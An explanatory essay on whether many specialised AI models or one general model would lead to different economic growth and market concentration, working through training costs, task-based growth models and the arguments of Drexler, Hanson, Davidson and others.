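# Whether many specialised AI models would lead to a different economic outcome from one general model

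## What is being counted, and which outcomes are compared

A specialised AI model is one trained or adapted to do well on a narrow range of tasks, such as reading chest scans or drafting leases. A general model does a wide range of tasks well. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether economic growth and who holds power will depend on which kind the world comes to rely on. Much of the disagreement is about facts that nobody can know yet. Some of it comes from people using "many AIs" to mean quite different quantities, and that part is easier to clear up once readers know how developers make these models and what they pay for.

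### One base model, many adaptations

Nearly all leading models today are neural networks, which use very large sets of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a sentence into an output such as the next word. Developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and after each mistake an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make that mistake less likely. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred independent experts. It produces a base model, often called a foundation model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

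The developer, or another firm it gives access to, can then adapt the base model to a job. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a dataset smaller than the original one, such as a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The cheapest method is to write standing instructions that precede every request, without changing the weights. The firm may also connect the model to its own documents, and it sells the result as, for example, a customer-service or legal assistant.

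These steps have different cost structures, and much of the economic argument depends on the difference. Training is a fixed cost, which the developer pays before serving any customers and which stays the same however many requests the model later answers. Inference, which means running the trained model, uses chip time and electricity for every request. *Neural Network Effects*, a post from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) with figures as of October 2024, put the cost of pre-training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars and described the cost of running one as relatively low.

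A little algebra makes the point exact. Let *F* be the cost of training the base model, *A* the cost of adapting it to one job, and *c* the cost of inference per request. A firm that makes *n* specialised models from one base and serves *q* requests in all spends

*F* + *nA* + *cq*,

so its average cost per request is (*F* + *nA*)/*q* + *c*. As *q* grows, the average falls towards *c*. Economists call this economies of scale, and *AI and the Economy* (2026) derives from it an important competitive advantage for larger firms. Notice also that *n* multiplies *A* but not *F*. Making several things together costs less than making them separately, which is what economists mean by economies of scope. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of a single model that can write holiday itineraries and also check code for errors.

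Suppose, with invented figures, that the base model costs $500 million and each adaptation $2 million. A hundred specialised models then cost $700 million to develop. A hundred models that each needed their own $500 million of training would cost $50 billion. (This exaggerates the saving, since a narrow model built from scratch can often make do with much less training.)

The saving depends on *A* being small, which it may not always be. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work that follows pre-training needs a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of human labour. The report adds that since January 2025, improvements in capability have come increasingly from that work and from extra computing at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel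 in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI companies were by then using more computing for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. He is well placed to judge this, but he was relying on what people say on Twitter. If each adaptation in the example cost $100 million instead of $2 million, the hundred models would cost $10.5 billion, nearly all of it for the adaptations, and they would look much more like a hundred separate investments.

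The cost of inference is "relatively low" compared with the cost of training, but the total is large for a firm with hundreds of millions of users. Models that generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer also use more computing per request than models that answer at once.

### Models, copies, owners of models, owners of computing capacity

A prediction that there will be many AIs could mean many models, many running copies, many firms that own models, or many firms that own the chips and data centres. There could be many of one and very few of another.

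Two models are distinct if their weights differ. Fine-tuning therefore creates a new model, but giving the same weights new instructions does not create one. The number of products is a poor guide to the number of models. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface and web access, while a hundred products that differ only in their instructions can all run on the same model.

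A data centre can load one model's weights onto many groups of chips and run all the copies at once, each on a different job. People easily confuse the number of models with the number of copies, as a 2023 exchange shows. Matthew Barnett credited Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, with correctly predicting millions of AIs instead of one huge system. A commenter on his post, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for "comprehensive AI services"), replied that there were millions only in the trivial sense that OpenAI ran many copies of GPT-4, and that in the sense that mattered there were "only a handful". They disagreed about which sense mattered, not about any number. Barnett had in mind whether the copies acted together as one agent, while the commenter had in mind that they were identical, with the same memories and largely the same values.

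The distinction also matters economically. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models firms that can employ both people and AI. It starts from the observation that copies of one AI model tend to be good and bad at the same things, whereas people differ. A team of people can cover for one another's weaknesses, so in the paper's model it can sometimes outperform an AI that is more competent than the team's members. A million copies of one AI model would therefore add a lot of labour, but much less variety than a million people would.

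When counting firms that own models, it matters which models they own. A start-up may own a fine-tuned model for tax advice and still depend entirely on the company that trained the base model. Among companies that produce base models, INET counted at least 14 that had surpassed the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, on popular benchmarks by October 2024. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* predicted that the market for the most advanced models would narrow to a small number of suppliers. The count of 14 does not refute this, because a company can surpass the original GPT-4 and still be well behind the leaders.

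The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These percentages are estimates because the data do not capture every chip owner. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips on which they train and run them. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from the large owners, according to Epoch AI. Because ownership and use differ so much, Epoch AI now publishes separate estimates of use. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and divides their computing among research, training and inference.

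Suppose one firm trains a base model, renting all its computing from a single cloud company, and sixty other companies adapt the model into a hundred specialised ones: forty for legal work, thirty for medicine and thirty for coding. At busy times, several hundred thousand copies are running. There are a hundred specialised models and sixty companies selling them, but only one owner of the base model and one owner of the computing capacity.

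A hospital in this world can choose from thirty medical models, so the market looks competitive to it. But if the base model's owner doubles its fee, the sellers of all thirty face the same increase, and if the base model has a flaw, all thirty may well share it. Whether power appears widely spread or concentrated therefore depends on whether one counts the hundred models or the owners of base models.

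Even the number of owners doesn't show the terms on which others have access. If the firm published the base model's weights, anyone could download the model and run it (an open-weight model). There would still be only one firm that had trained a base model, but the sixty companies could keep their own copies and run them on whatever computers they liked. The firm could no longer cut them off by closing its service, though they would still depend on whoever owned the computers.

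### Growth path and concentration

People who ask whether the number of models "makes a difference" usually mean a difference to one of two outcomes. The first is the growth path, which is how output, wages and the shares of income going to labour and capital change over time. It depends heavily on task coverage, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do at least as cheaply as people, and on how quickly that share rises. The second is concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold sales, capability or control. A claim about concentration is incomplete unless it specifies the layer, or stage of supply, which may be chips, computing capacity, base models, specialised models or the applications that customers see. In the example above, thirty sellers could share the sales of medical models while one firm controlled the base model.

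One of the two outcomes can change without the other. With the same hundred models, abilities and running costs, a single firm could own every model, or a hundred independent firms could each own one built on its own base. Lawyers, doctors and programmers could get the same work done at the same cost of supply in both cases. As a first approximation, output would be the same, but the income from the models would be distributed very differently.

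Timing can differ even when ownership does not. A single firm could release specialised models one occupation at a time over twenty years, or a general model that covers all those occupations within one year. One firm owns the base-model layer in both cases, so concentration there is identical, but the growth path differs. In the slow case a paralegal has years to retrain before AI reaches the next occupation, whereas in the fast case every occupation changes at once.

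So an argument that the number of models has no effect on output can be sound without establishing who owns the models, and proof that ownership will stay narrow would not show whether growth will be fast or slow. Ownership can still affect the growth path through prices. A sole owner can charge a markup, a price above its cost of supplying one more unit, and some customers who would have used the model at cost will then go without, which lowers output. The markup also raises capital's share of income, which is part of the growth path. But this link between the two outcomes requires a further argument about prices and does not follow from the number of models.

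### The four positions

Some people think the economic outcome depends only on which tasks AI can do and how much they cost, so it does not matter whether one model does them or thousands do. Others think many specialised models would bring slower change and wider competition, because each skill needs its own investment and different firms will invest in different skills. A third group expects a general model to outperform the specialised models and replace them, so that a world of many models would be temporary. A fourth group expects many models to exist but does not think this would spread power, because all of them may depend on base models and computing capacity that a few firms own.

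The texts behind these positions span almost seven years. In January 2019, Drexler described advanced AI as a growing collection of services. The economist Robin Hanson replied that February in *How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019), with a comparison to the reasons firms stay small or grow large. Barnett's revision, which brought in base models, followed in 2023. In November 2025, Sutskever predicted in an exchange with Patel that competition would push AI companies to specialise.

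Drexler, Hanson and Sutskever all give arguments for the second view, but they do not all accept both halves of it. Drexler expected the automation of AI research to speed up AI progress, and Sutskever told Patel that very rapid economic growth was possible. They mainly argue for many suppliers or many services, and their arguments support slow growth less than the view's label suggests. The two 2019 texts came out before companies routinely trained one large language model and adapted it to everything, so when Drexler wrote of many services, he could not have been thinking of a hundred services that share one firm's base model.

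## The case that the number of models does not change the growth path

Some writers define advanced AI in a way that makes the number of models irrelevant. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, Holden Karnofsky uses the term PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that could do everything people now do to advance science and technology. The term covers "either a single system or a collection of systems".

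Karnofsky states one reason explicitly. He thinks the debate over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, had collected unnecessary baggage, and that something narrower would be enough to transform the world this century. Another reason is implicit in his argument. Innovation depends on minds, and the number of human minds grows slowly. If AI could do the work of those minds, new ideas would lead to more and better AI systems, which would lead to more ideas. This requires AI to fill every role in research, but one system could fill them all or a hundred could fill one each. Karnofsky expects many kinds: AIs that write papers, AIs that design manufacturing processes, "manager" AIs that allocate the work and others that judge it, each kind with its own source of revenue. At some point a set of them can do everything that used to require a person, and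 he refers to the set in the singular for convenience.

He also worries about conflict between PASTA systems with different goals. The number matters there, because conflict requires more than one system.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, leaves the number open in much the same way. Davidson studied how long it would take to get from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He defines AGI as AI that can perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and adds in a footnote that this could be one generally capable AI or many narrow ones working together. He thinks his model "sits better" with many narrow AIs.

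Davidson chose to measure the share of tasks AI can do rather than GDP growth, because bottlenecks might keep growth low for years even with very capable AI. The share of tasks also fits existing economic models of automation. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020 and counts it only if switching to AI would be profitable and organisations could make the switch within a year. On this measure, a general model that does 40% of tasks gets the same score as forty specialists that each do a different 1%. Davidson admits several weaknesses, including that he leaves out how AI's ability to do a task may depend on whether it already does neighbouring tasks. That omission matters here because one would expect a general model to have an advantage on neighbouring tasks.

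To show that the number of models is irrelevant, and not just define it as irrelevant, one needs an account of how output depends on AI. One can then check whether the number appears in that account.

### Output in a task-based model

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as a further stage of automation and stress that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, asks what would happen if machines could do every task more cheaply than people. Neither the claim nor the question refers to the number of machines or models. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out an answer in enough detail to follow.

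All the work in the economy can be divided into a very large number of small tasks of equal weight. AI can do a share *b* of them, called its task coverage, and only people can do the rest. *K* is AI capacity, measured so that one unit does as much of a task as one unit of labour, and *L* is the amount of labour. (Korinek and Suh use *K* for capital in general.) As long as labour is scarcer than AI capacity, people work only on the tasks AI can't do. Each covered task then gets *K*/*b* units of AI capacity, and each remaining task gets *L*/(1−*b*) units of labour.

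The last ingredient is how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, tasks are complements: a law firm with unlimited typing and only one barrister can't argue many cases. At an elasticity of 0.5, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work done on each task, an average that stays close to the smallest amounts. So

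1/*Y* = *b* × *b*/*K* + (1−*b*) × (1−*b*)/*L*,

and therefore

*Y* = 1/(*b*²/*K* + (1−*b*)²/*L*).

Output depends on coverage, AI capacity and labour. The number of models appears nowhere.

The derivation can be extended to include the number of models. Suppose two specialised models split the covered tasks, the first covering a share *b*₁ with capacity *K*₁ and the second *b*₂ with *K*₂. The term *b*²/*K* becomes *b*₁²/*K*₁ + *b*₂²/*K*₂. If the owners of the computers move capacity to wherever it earns most, every covered task ends up with the same amount. *K*₁/*b*₁ and *K*₂/*b*₂ then both equal *K*/*b*, and the two terms add up to *b*²/*K* again. The same result holds for a hundred models.

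This depends on whether capacity can move between models. Suppose two models each cover a quarter of all tasks, and the economy has ten units of capacity and one unit of labour. If nine units of capacity could run only the first model and one unit only the second, output would be 3.13, compared with 3.64 if capacity could move freely. But a data centre can usually load a different model onto the same chips, so this is probably a minor concern.

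### What happens as coverage rises

Keep *K* = 10 and *L* = 1, and let AI learn more tasks.

| Task coverage | AI work per covered task | Labour per remaining task | Output | Wage | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 3.64 | 3.31 | 91% |
| 0.7 | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.19 | 4.66 | 65% |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 10 | 10.99 | 1.21 | 11% |

Output triples between the first row and the last, although the economy has no more computers or people. At half coverage, each task AI can do gets 20 units of work and each task it can't do gets only 2, which limits total output. As AI takes over more tasks, people move to the remaining ones, and by 90% coverage each of those gets 10 units. AI work per covered task falls from 20 units to 11.1, but this matters little because those tasks had plenty to spare.

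Labour's share falls because labour stops being the scarce input. In a competitive market, each input earns what one more unit of it would add to output. At half coverage, labour is the bottleneck, so an extra worker adds a hundred times as much output as an extra unit of AI capacity. At 90% coverage, the worker adds only 1.2 times as much, and there are ten units of AI capacity earning income for every unit of labour.

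The wage rises before it falls, which comparing only the first and last rows would not show. Korinek and Suh separate two effects. Automation makes the economy more productive, which raises the value of the work still left to people, but it also pushes more people into fewer tasks, which lowers the value of each person's work. In this example the first effect is stronger until coverage reaches about 70%, after which the second is stronger and the wage falls.

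At a coverage of 10/11, about 91%, the amounts per task are equal. Output is then 11 and the wage is 1, and neither changes if AI learns more tasks. Capacity is fixed at ten units, so covering another task only takes AI work away from some other task.

### Equal coverage, equal cost, equal timing

If a hundred specialists cover the same tasks as one general model, do the work at the same cost and become available at the same time, output and wages will be the same. Any of these three conditions can fail, and the example gives some idea of how much each failure would matter.

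The first possible difference is coverage, the share of tasks that AI can do. Specialists might stop at 91% of tasks because nobody finds it worthwhile to train one for the rest, while a general model learns them all. With ten units of AI capacity, this gap makes no difference to output. With a hundred units, output is about 55 at 90% coverage and 101 at full coverage, while the wage is about 30 at 90% coverage and 1 at full coverage. The last tasks therefore matter much more when AI capacity is plentiful. Korinek and Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and capital accumulation, and in this example a small gap in coverage is enough to keep wages high.

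The effect of cost is harder to judge. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of how investment in AI affects the economy, the most advanced model available does every automated task, including simple ones that a smaller model might do for less. A footnote acknowledges this simplification and says it should have "very modest quantitative implications". That judgement may be right, but the simulation did not test it. If specialists needed half the computing for the same work, ten units of capacity would become twenty. Output would then rise by 5% at 50% coverage, where AI work is already abundant, and by 80% at 90% coverage. This example favours the specialists because it halves the computing needed for every covered task, while the footnote concerns only the simpler ones. Still, the simplification could matter more as coverage rises, even if it is harmless now.

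One general model may also avoid the cost of coordinating specialists. *Organizing Intelligence* treats coordination as an ability separate from competence at tasks, and describes current AI models as fairly poor at it. When a job is divided among twenty specialised models, a person or another system has to pass work between them and notice when the pieces don't fit. If that takes a lot of human time, the specialists cost more per finished job even when each one is cheaper at its own part.

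The scenarios that Korinek and Suh simulate differ most in timing. One path to full automation takes twenty years and another takes five, but both reach the same end state. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises these scenarios and names the complexity of tasks and the speed of AI progress as the drivers of output and wages. It does not include the number of models, though that number could affect the speed of progress.

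Davidson's report contains a hint that the number of models would change the growth path, or at least that their generality would. He measures difficulty in "effective compute", the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the quality of the training algorithms. His best guess is that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. In a simple version of his calculation, crossing that gap without any help from AI takes about eight years. If the gap were only a hundredfold, it would take two or three. He also compares his results with a model in which intelligence is a single scale, so AI gets better at everything together. In that model, the whole transition takes between six months and two years. Davidson objects that this ignores how much earlier AI will surpass people at some tasks than at others. His objection seems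 right for AI so far, but the comparison shows that the generality of AI's abilities can change the growth path in his framework, even though he is indifferent to the number of systems.

The number of models might still affect the growth path, mainly through the cost of covering another task, the prices owners charge, and the speed at which AI improves AI.

### The cost of covering another task

In both *GATE* and Davidson's model, AI can do a task once the largest training run passes that task's size threshold. Increasing investment in the largest run therefore extends the range of tasks AI can do across the whole economy. Both publications acknowledge that their models leave out data about particular tasks, although one would expect this input to differ most between specialised models.

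*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI's productivity at a task as depending on the data available for that task, which the economy produces as a by-product of doing the work. A law firm's old cases help to train AI for legal work but may do nothing for surgery. The paper first solves the model with no spillovers, meaning that data from one task are useless for every other. It then lets data from one task improve AI's performance at others, and compares the outcomes.

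When tasks are complements, as in the worked example, the economy moves slowly towards full automation, even without spillovers. With a fixed amount of capital, the share of tasks left to people falls as a power law in time, so each halving takes longer than the one before. For example, if the share fell in proportion to 1/time, going from 10% to 5% would take as long as it had taken to reach 10%. People keep the remaining tasks even when AI can do them, because the computing power is worth more on other tasks.

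When tasks are easy enough to substitute for one another, the long-run outcome changes too. Without spillovers, capital flows to the tasks that already have the most data, those tasks generate more data, and the rest may never be automated. Wages then grow without limit. But if some chain of spillovers connects every task to every other, full automation follows however substitutable the tasks are. The pattern of spillovers affects how fast this happens. If links are strong within a core of data-rich industries but weak between that core and everything else, the core can automate rapidly while people still do most of the work in the wider economy.

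This is the most serious formal challenge to the view that only coverage and cost matter, since it concerns what determines coverage. But the spillovers in the paper are between tasks, and they don't necessarily require a single model. A hundred specialists could benefit from one another's data if their developers pooled it or started from a shared base model, though they would lose much of the benefit if each developer kept its data to itself, even if the technology allowed sharing. So the paper gives a reason to care whether learning is shared, and the number of models is at best a rough indicator of that. The paper is also theoretical, so it doesn't show how strong the spillovers are in practice.

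There is some evidence that the cost of adaptation slows automation. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises a cost study of computer vision, one of the most developed areas of AI. The study considered how well a system must perform for a given job, what the labour costs, and whether a firm would find the change worthwhile. It predicts that firms will first automate the tasks where doing so is already cost-effective, causing significant disruption, and that automation will then slow because the remaining tasks have to wait for large falls in the cost of AI or for new ways of doing business. This second phase would be shorter if a general model could take on the remaining tasks with little adaptation, and could be long if every task needed its own expensive specialist model.

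### The price that owners charge

Korinek and Suh assume perfect markets, so AI capacity earns exactly what it adds to output and nobody charges a markup. *GATE* replaces the market with a social planner who allocates everything for the benefit of a representative household, to avoid "potentially arbitrary choices about market structures". That is a reasonable way to keep a large simulation manageable, but with these assumptions neither model could have found an effect of market power on growth. Aghion and colleagues had already raised the role of market structure as a question in 2017.

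The assumption leaves out the possibility that a single owner could earn more by leaving AI capacity idle. In the worked example with half coverage, there are ten units of AI capacity and one unit of labour. Under competition, all the capacity is in use and AI work is so plentiful that each unit earns very little. Total output is 3.64, of which the owners together receive 0.33. If one owner held all ten units, with no rivals and, for simplicity, no running costs, that owner could switch off nine units and rent out the tenth. The price of AI work would rise so much that the owner's income would triple to 1.00, while output would fall to 2.00 and the wage would fall from 3.31 to 1.00.

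The loss depends heavily on coverage and the number of owners. At 90% coverage, the same owner would earn 9.78 by running everything and less by holding back, because the covered tasks could use more capacity than the owner has. At half coverage, two owners with five units each would both run at full capacity if they decided independently, since each would gain too little from raising the price. The sole owner could run one model or a hundred, so many models would lead to lower prices than one only if there were also more independent owners at whichever layer sets the price.

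AI work can have a high price without a markup. In an extension of their model, Korinek and Suh find that computing capacity can earn very high returns for a time, possibly a long one, simply because it is scarce. Markups can also arise among the firms that use AI. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, assume that firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI, and predict that large users gain market share at first but lose it later, when smaller firms also adopt AI. Cheap ready-made specialist models might bring that second stage forward, but so might a general model that worked without adaptation.

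### The speed at which AI improves AI

Every task counts the same in the equation for output, but tasks can't all count the same for growth, because some help to produce the AI that does all the others. Two economies with 20% coverage can be on very different growth paths if the 20% includes AI research in only one of them.

Davidson's simulations estimate the size of this effect. With his best-guess inputs and no contribution from AI, the step from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks takes about twelve years. It takes about five when AI also speeds up research on chips and algorithms and raises GDP, which pays for larger training runs. Allowing that AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy shortens the median from about four years to about three. Korinek and Suh get a similar result when they add an innovation sector to their model. Automating innovation raises all returns,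 including wages, and enough automation makes output grow much faster.

The number of models could affect this in two ways. Specialists might have an advantage because a developer could concentrate on AI research and train a specialist in it long before anyone had a model that could also run a hotel or teach a class. A general model, or at least a shared base, might have an advantage because improvements could spread more easily. Davidson represents all algorithmic progress as one quantity, so a better algorithm makes AI better at everything. *GATE* does the same, and lists the single dimension among its limitations. If a hundred specialists were so different that each needed its own research, a given research effort would have to be divided among them, and improvements would spread more slowly than Davidson's model or *GATE* implies. An improvement to a shared base model could reach all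 hundred.

A set of specialised models could speed up research before it covered every research skill. Davidson calculates that automating half of all research tasks would make annual progress two to eight times faster, and that automating three-quarters would make it about four to sixty times faster. The lower figures come from people moving to the remaining tasks. The higher figures assume an unlimited supply of AI work on the automated tasks, and they depend on a guess about bottlenecks for which he has only weakly relevant evidence. Even the lower figures are a little optimistic, because he assumes researchers can change tasks without delay.

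## The case that many specialised models make a different world

People who expect many specialised models usually think these would differ from a general model in coverage, cost or timing. Some think AI will have to learn most skills separately, and some think small models will be cheaper. Others focus more on ownership and expect different firms to pay for different skills.

### General capability as a set of services

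Drexler describes AI as a set of services, such as translation or route planning in a self-driving car. He defines them by what they do for users and leaves open how they work inside. Each service is bounded, meaning that it takes one kind of request, returns one kind of result and stops. General capability is then a collection of services that keeps growing, because one of them is the development of new services. Drexler says the "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means practically the same as the "general" in AGI, but he rejects the assumption that a single agent must have all the capabilities.

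A bounded service can still have broad knowledge. Knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry would improve a translation system, which would use it only to translate. This makes Drexler's forecast easier to reconcile with today's language models, which he did not foresee. It also means that many services would not necessarily require many separately trained models.

Drexler expects separate learning mainly because of how knowledge is organised. People learn organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations in parallel, and progress in one rarely has to wait for progress in another. Running a chemical plant takes all four, but the manager's own knowledge overlaps only slightly with each specialist's. Drexler thinks machine learning will follow the same pattern. He cites a translation model that Shazeer and colleagues built in 2017, in which a managing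 component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small "expert" networks. The experts' specialities emerged during training, and the design allowed a thousandfold increase in the model's capacity. This is good evidence that dividing the labour helps, but because one team trained all the experts together as parts of one model, it is weak evidence on whether the labour would be divided between separate models, let alone separate firms.

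A market of specialised services also needs a way to match requests to services. Drexler imagines a space of all possible tasks, in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region. Deep-learning systems already represent pictures, products and search queries as positions in such spaces, and can find the nearest matches among ten million items in milliseconds. A request that no service covers would go to a slower service that builds a new one. The first customer would wait for the new service and pay for its training, and later customers could use it immediately.

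With many specialised models, the share of tasks that AI can do would grow piece by piece, which is one reason to expect gradual change. The pace depends on how long it takes to cover each missing task. Human checking would also take time. Hanson quotes Peter McCluskey, a reviewer of the report, who considered what would happen if people had to break the goal of curing cancer into narrower goals and approve each one. McCluskey guessed that cures would arrive later than with a single agent, "maybe by hours, maybe by months". Even months would be a small delay compared with the difference between a five-year and a twenty-year path to full automation.

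### Finite resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, Yann LeCun and colleagues, 2026) argues for specialists on grounds of capability and hardly mentions markets. It argues that directing a finite amount of energy at a limited set of tasks will outperform spreading the same energy over infinitely many, since the energy per task then approaches zero. It also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no learning algorithm is best for every possible problem. Finally, it points to negative transfer, in which learning tasks together makes a model worse because they compete for its capacity or pull its weights in opposite directions.

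Goldfeder and colleagues' main example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its developers designed its network and training for that one purpose, and it was far more accurate than earlier methods. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that an AI trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry could match a protein specialist, unless it developed specialised parts inside itself.

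The energy argument and the theorem are weaker than they look when applied to an economy. People pay for a large but finite number of tasks, and those tasks have a lot in common (most office work involves reading the same language). The theorem covers all possible problems, including a vast number that have no pattern and that nobody will pay to solve.

Finite energy also doesn't favour specialists when the total budgets are equal. If developers split $100 million evenly across ten tasks, each task gets $10 million whether they train one model or ten. The results differ only if tasks help or hinder one another when a single model learns them together. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that either can happen, so their conclusion depends on how often the hindrance outweighs the help, which has to be tested by experiment.

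Limited resources matter more when firms compete. A firm that spreads $1 billion evenly over a hundred tasks spends $10 million on each, so a firm that spends $20 million on contract law alone outspends it on that task. To keep up, the larger firm would have to gain a good deal from sharing across tasks, or put more of its money into contract law.

The paper also deals with a well-known objection based on Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", the observation that methods that use more computing power tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of the subject. The reply is that developers may need to know less and less about proteins, but a system for folding proteins will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. That seems right, though it doesn't show how large the benefit will be.

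Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected to the claim that human intelligence isn't general. They say the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with realistic amounts of all three, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides could be right, because they mean different things by "general". For the economy, what matters is how much time, memory and data it takes to learn the next useful job. Their paper proposes measuring AI by how fast it learns new tasks. A system that did well on this measure would produce specialists, but it would itself be a general learner, and its owner could own all the specialists.

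### A hundred models for the price of one

If equal budgets give specialists no automatic advantage, there must be another reason to expect more from dividing a budget. Drexler (2025) offers one in *Orchestrating Intelligence*: the computing needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters (weights) could instead train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each.

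The calculation assumes that the computing needed to train a model rises with the square of the model's size. Each token, a short piece of text that the model reads in training, has to pass through the whole network, so training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes computing roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Developers who want the best model for a given budget increase *D* in proportion to *N*, which makes the computing roughly proportional to *N*². A model one tenth the size therefore needs about one hundredth of the computing.

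Suppose *r* is 20, so that developers use 20 tokens for every parameter. The same budget then divides as follows.

| Parameters per model | Number of models | Parameters in all | Tokens per model | Tokens in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion | 10 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 50 billion | 100 | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 50 trillion | 100 billion | 1,000 trillion |

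The smaller models are attractive because together they have 10 or 100 times as many parameters for storing knowledge as the single general model, as the third column shows. Each is also cheaper to run, because every token passes through fewer parameters. Drexler estimates that this gives 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

The problem is the amount of training data, shown in the last column. A hundred models need a hundred trillion tokens between them, ten times as many as the single large model. That is one trillion each, and there may not be a trillion tokens about cardiology. If developers fill the gap with general text, and do the same for the other ninety-nine models, all of the models will spend most of their training learning the same things.

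Training cost also stops rising with the square of model size if the amount of text stays fixed. If each 50-billion-parameter model had to read the same ten trillion tokens as the large one, it would cost a tenth as much to train rather than a hundredth, and the budget would pay for ten models instead of a hundred. The cost of reinforcement learning also rises roughly in proportion to model size, for a given number of practice attempts of a given length.

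The calculation also counts models without measuring how good they are. *Orchestrating Intelligence* mentions some that were strong for their size in 2025, including a 24-billion-parameter model for chemistry and a 32-billion-parameter one for programming. Most models for vision, speech recognition and robot control were even smaller. These examples make it plausible that a small specialist can be good enough for many jobs, but they don't show that a hundred of them would match a large general model on all tasks.

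Fine-tuning would use less of the original budget than any option in the table. Training one base model of 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 1% of that budget. If each specialist needs another 10 billion tokens of training in its own field, a hundred of them take another 1%. The developer therefore uses 2% of the budget in total, but all the specialists depend on one base model.

### What has held specialisation back

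Drexler argues that companies kept building bigger general models, despite the large potential saving, because the main burden of specialisation is expert work rather than computing. Someone has to decide where a specialised model would be worthwhile, select the training data, judge the results and recognise what the model can't do. The people who know how to do this for heart disease work in hospitals and universities, and few of them can train a neural network. Engineers at AI companies can't judge a model's cardiology, so they concentrated on things they could judge, notably software. Companies avoided the problem by training one model on everything, since money was easier to get than experts' time.

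Coordination was the other cost. According to *Orchestrating Intelligence*, it often cancelled out the benefit, even where specialisation was practical.

Drexler thinks both barriers are now falling. Fine-tuning services let experts adapt a model without engineering skills, and AI assistants can help them choose data and design tests. A large general model can divide a job and assign the parts. His example is Biomni, a Stanford system in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Much of that is ordinary software, though some of the packages contain AI models, so Biomni is better evidence that a general model can coordinate many tools than that many specialised models will replace a general one.

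His forecast still includes a general model, but "generality" becomes one speciality among others. The general model's role is like that of a prime contractor who builds an aircraft from other firms' parts. Whether this favours many suppliers depends on how easily customers can switch between general models. If one general model chose the specialists for most jobs, its owner could favour its own specialist models.

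### Why firms stay limited in size

One firm could own a hundred models as easily as one, so cheap specialised models don't guarantee many firms. Hanson suspects that predictions of one all-purpose AI repeat an old mistake about the size of firms. Many intelligent people agreed with Marx and Engels, who expected capitalism to produce a dominant monopolist in each industry and the monopolists to merge into a few giants. According to Hanson, most scholars today don't think that firms would become huge even without regulation.

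Hanson uses "lumpy" in two senses. Innovation is lumpy if progress comes in a few large pieces, in which case one team might make a discovery so large that nobody could catch up. He had argued before that innovation is rarely that lumpy. Tasks are lumpy if dividing them among several services would be much less efficient than giving them all to one. He says Drexler's critics expect tasks to come in large lumps.

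Economists have studied a similar choice, called "make or buy", such as whether a carmaker should make its own seats or buy them from a supplier. Firms do better to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, or what would be hard to specify in a contract with a supplier. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

A hospital could pay a supplier to read chest scans under a simple contract that sets a price per scan and a maximum error rate. Advice on which departments to expand would be harder to contract for, because the model would need constant access to the hospital's plans and good advice would be difficult to define in advance. Hanson's reasoning suggests that many independent suppliers would read scans and fewer would give advice.

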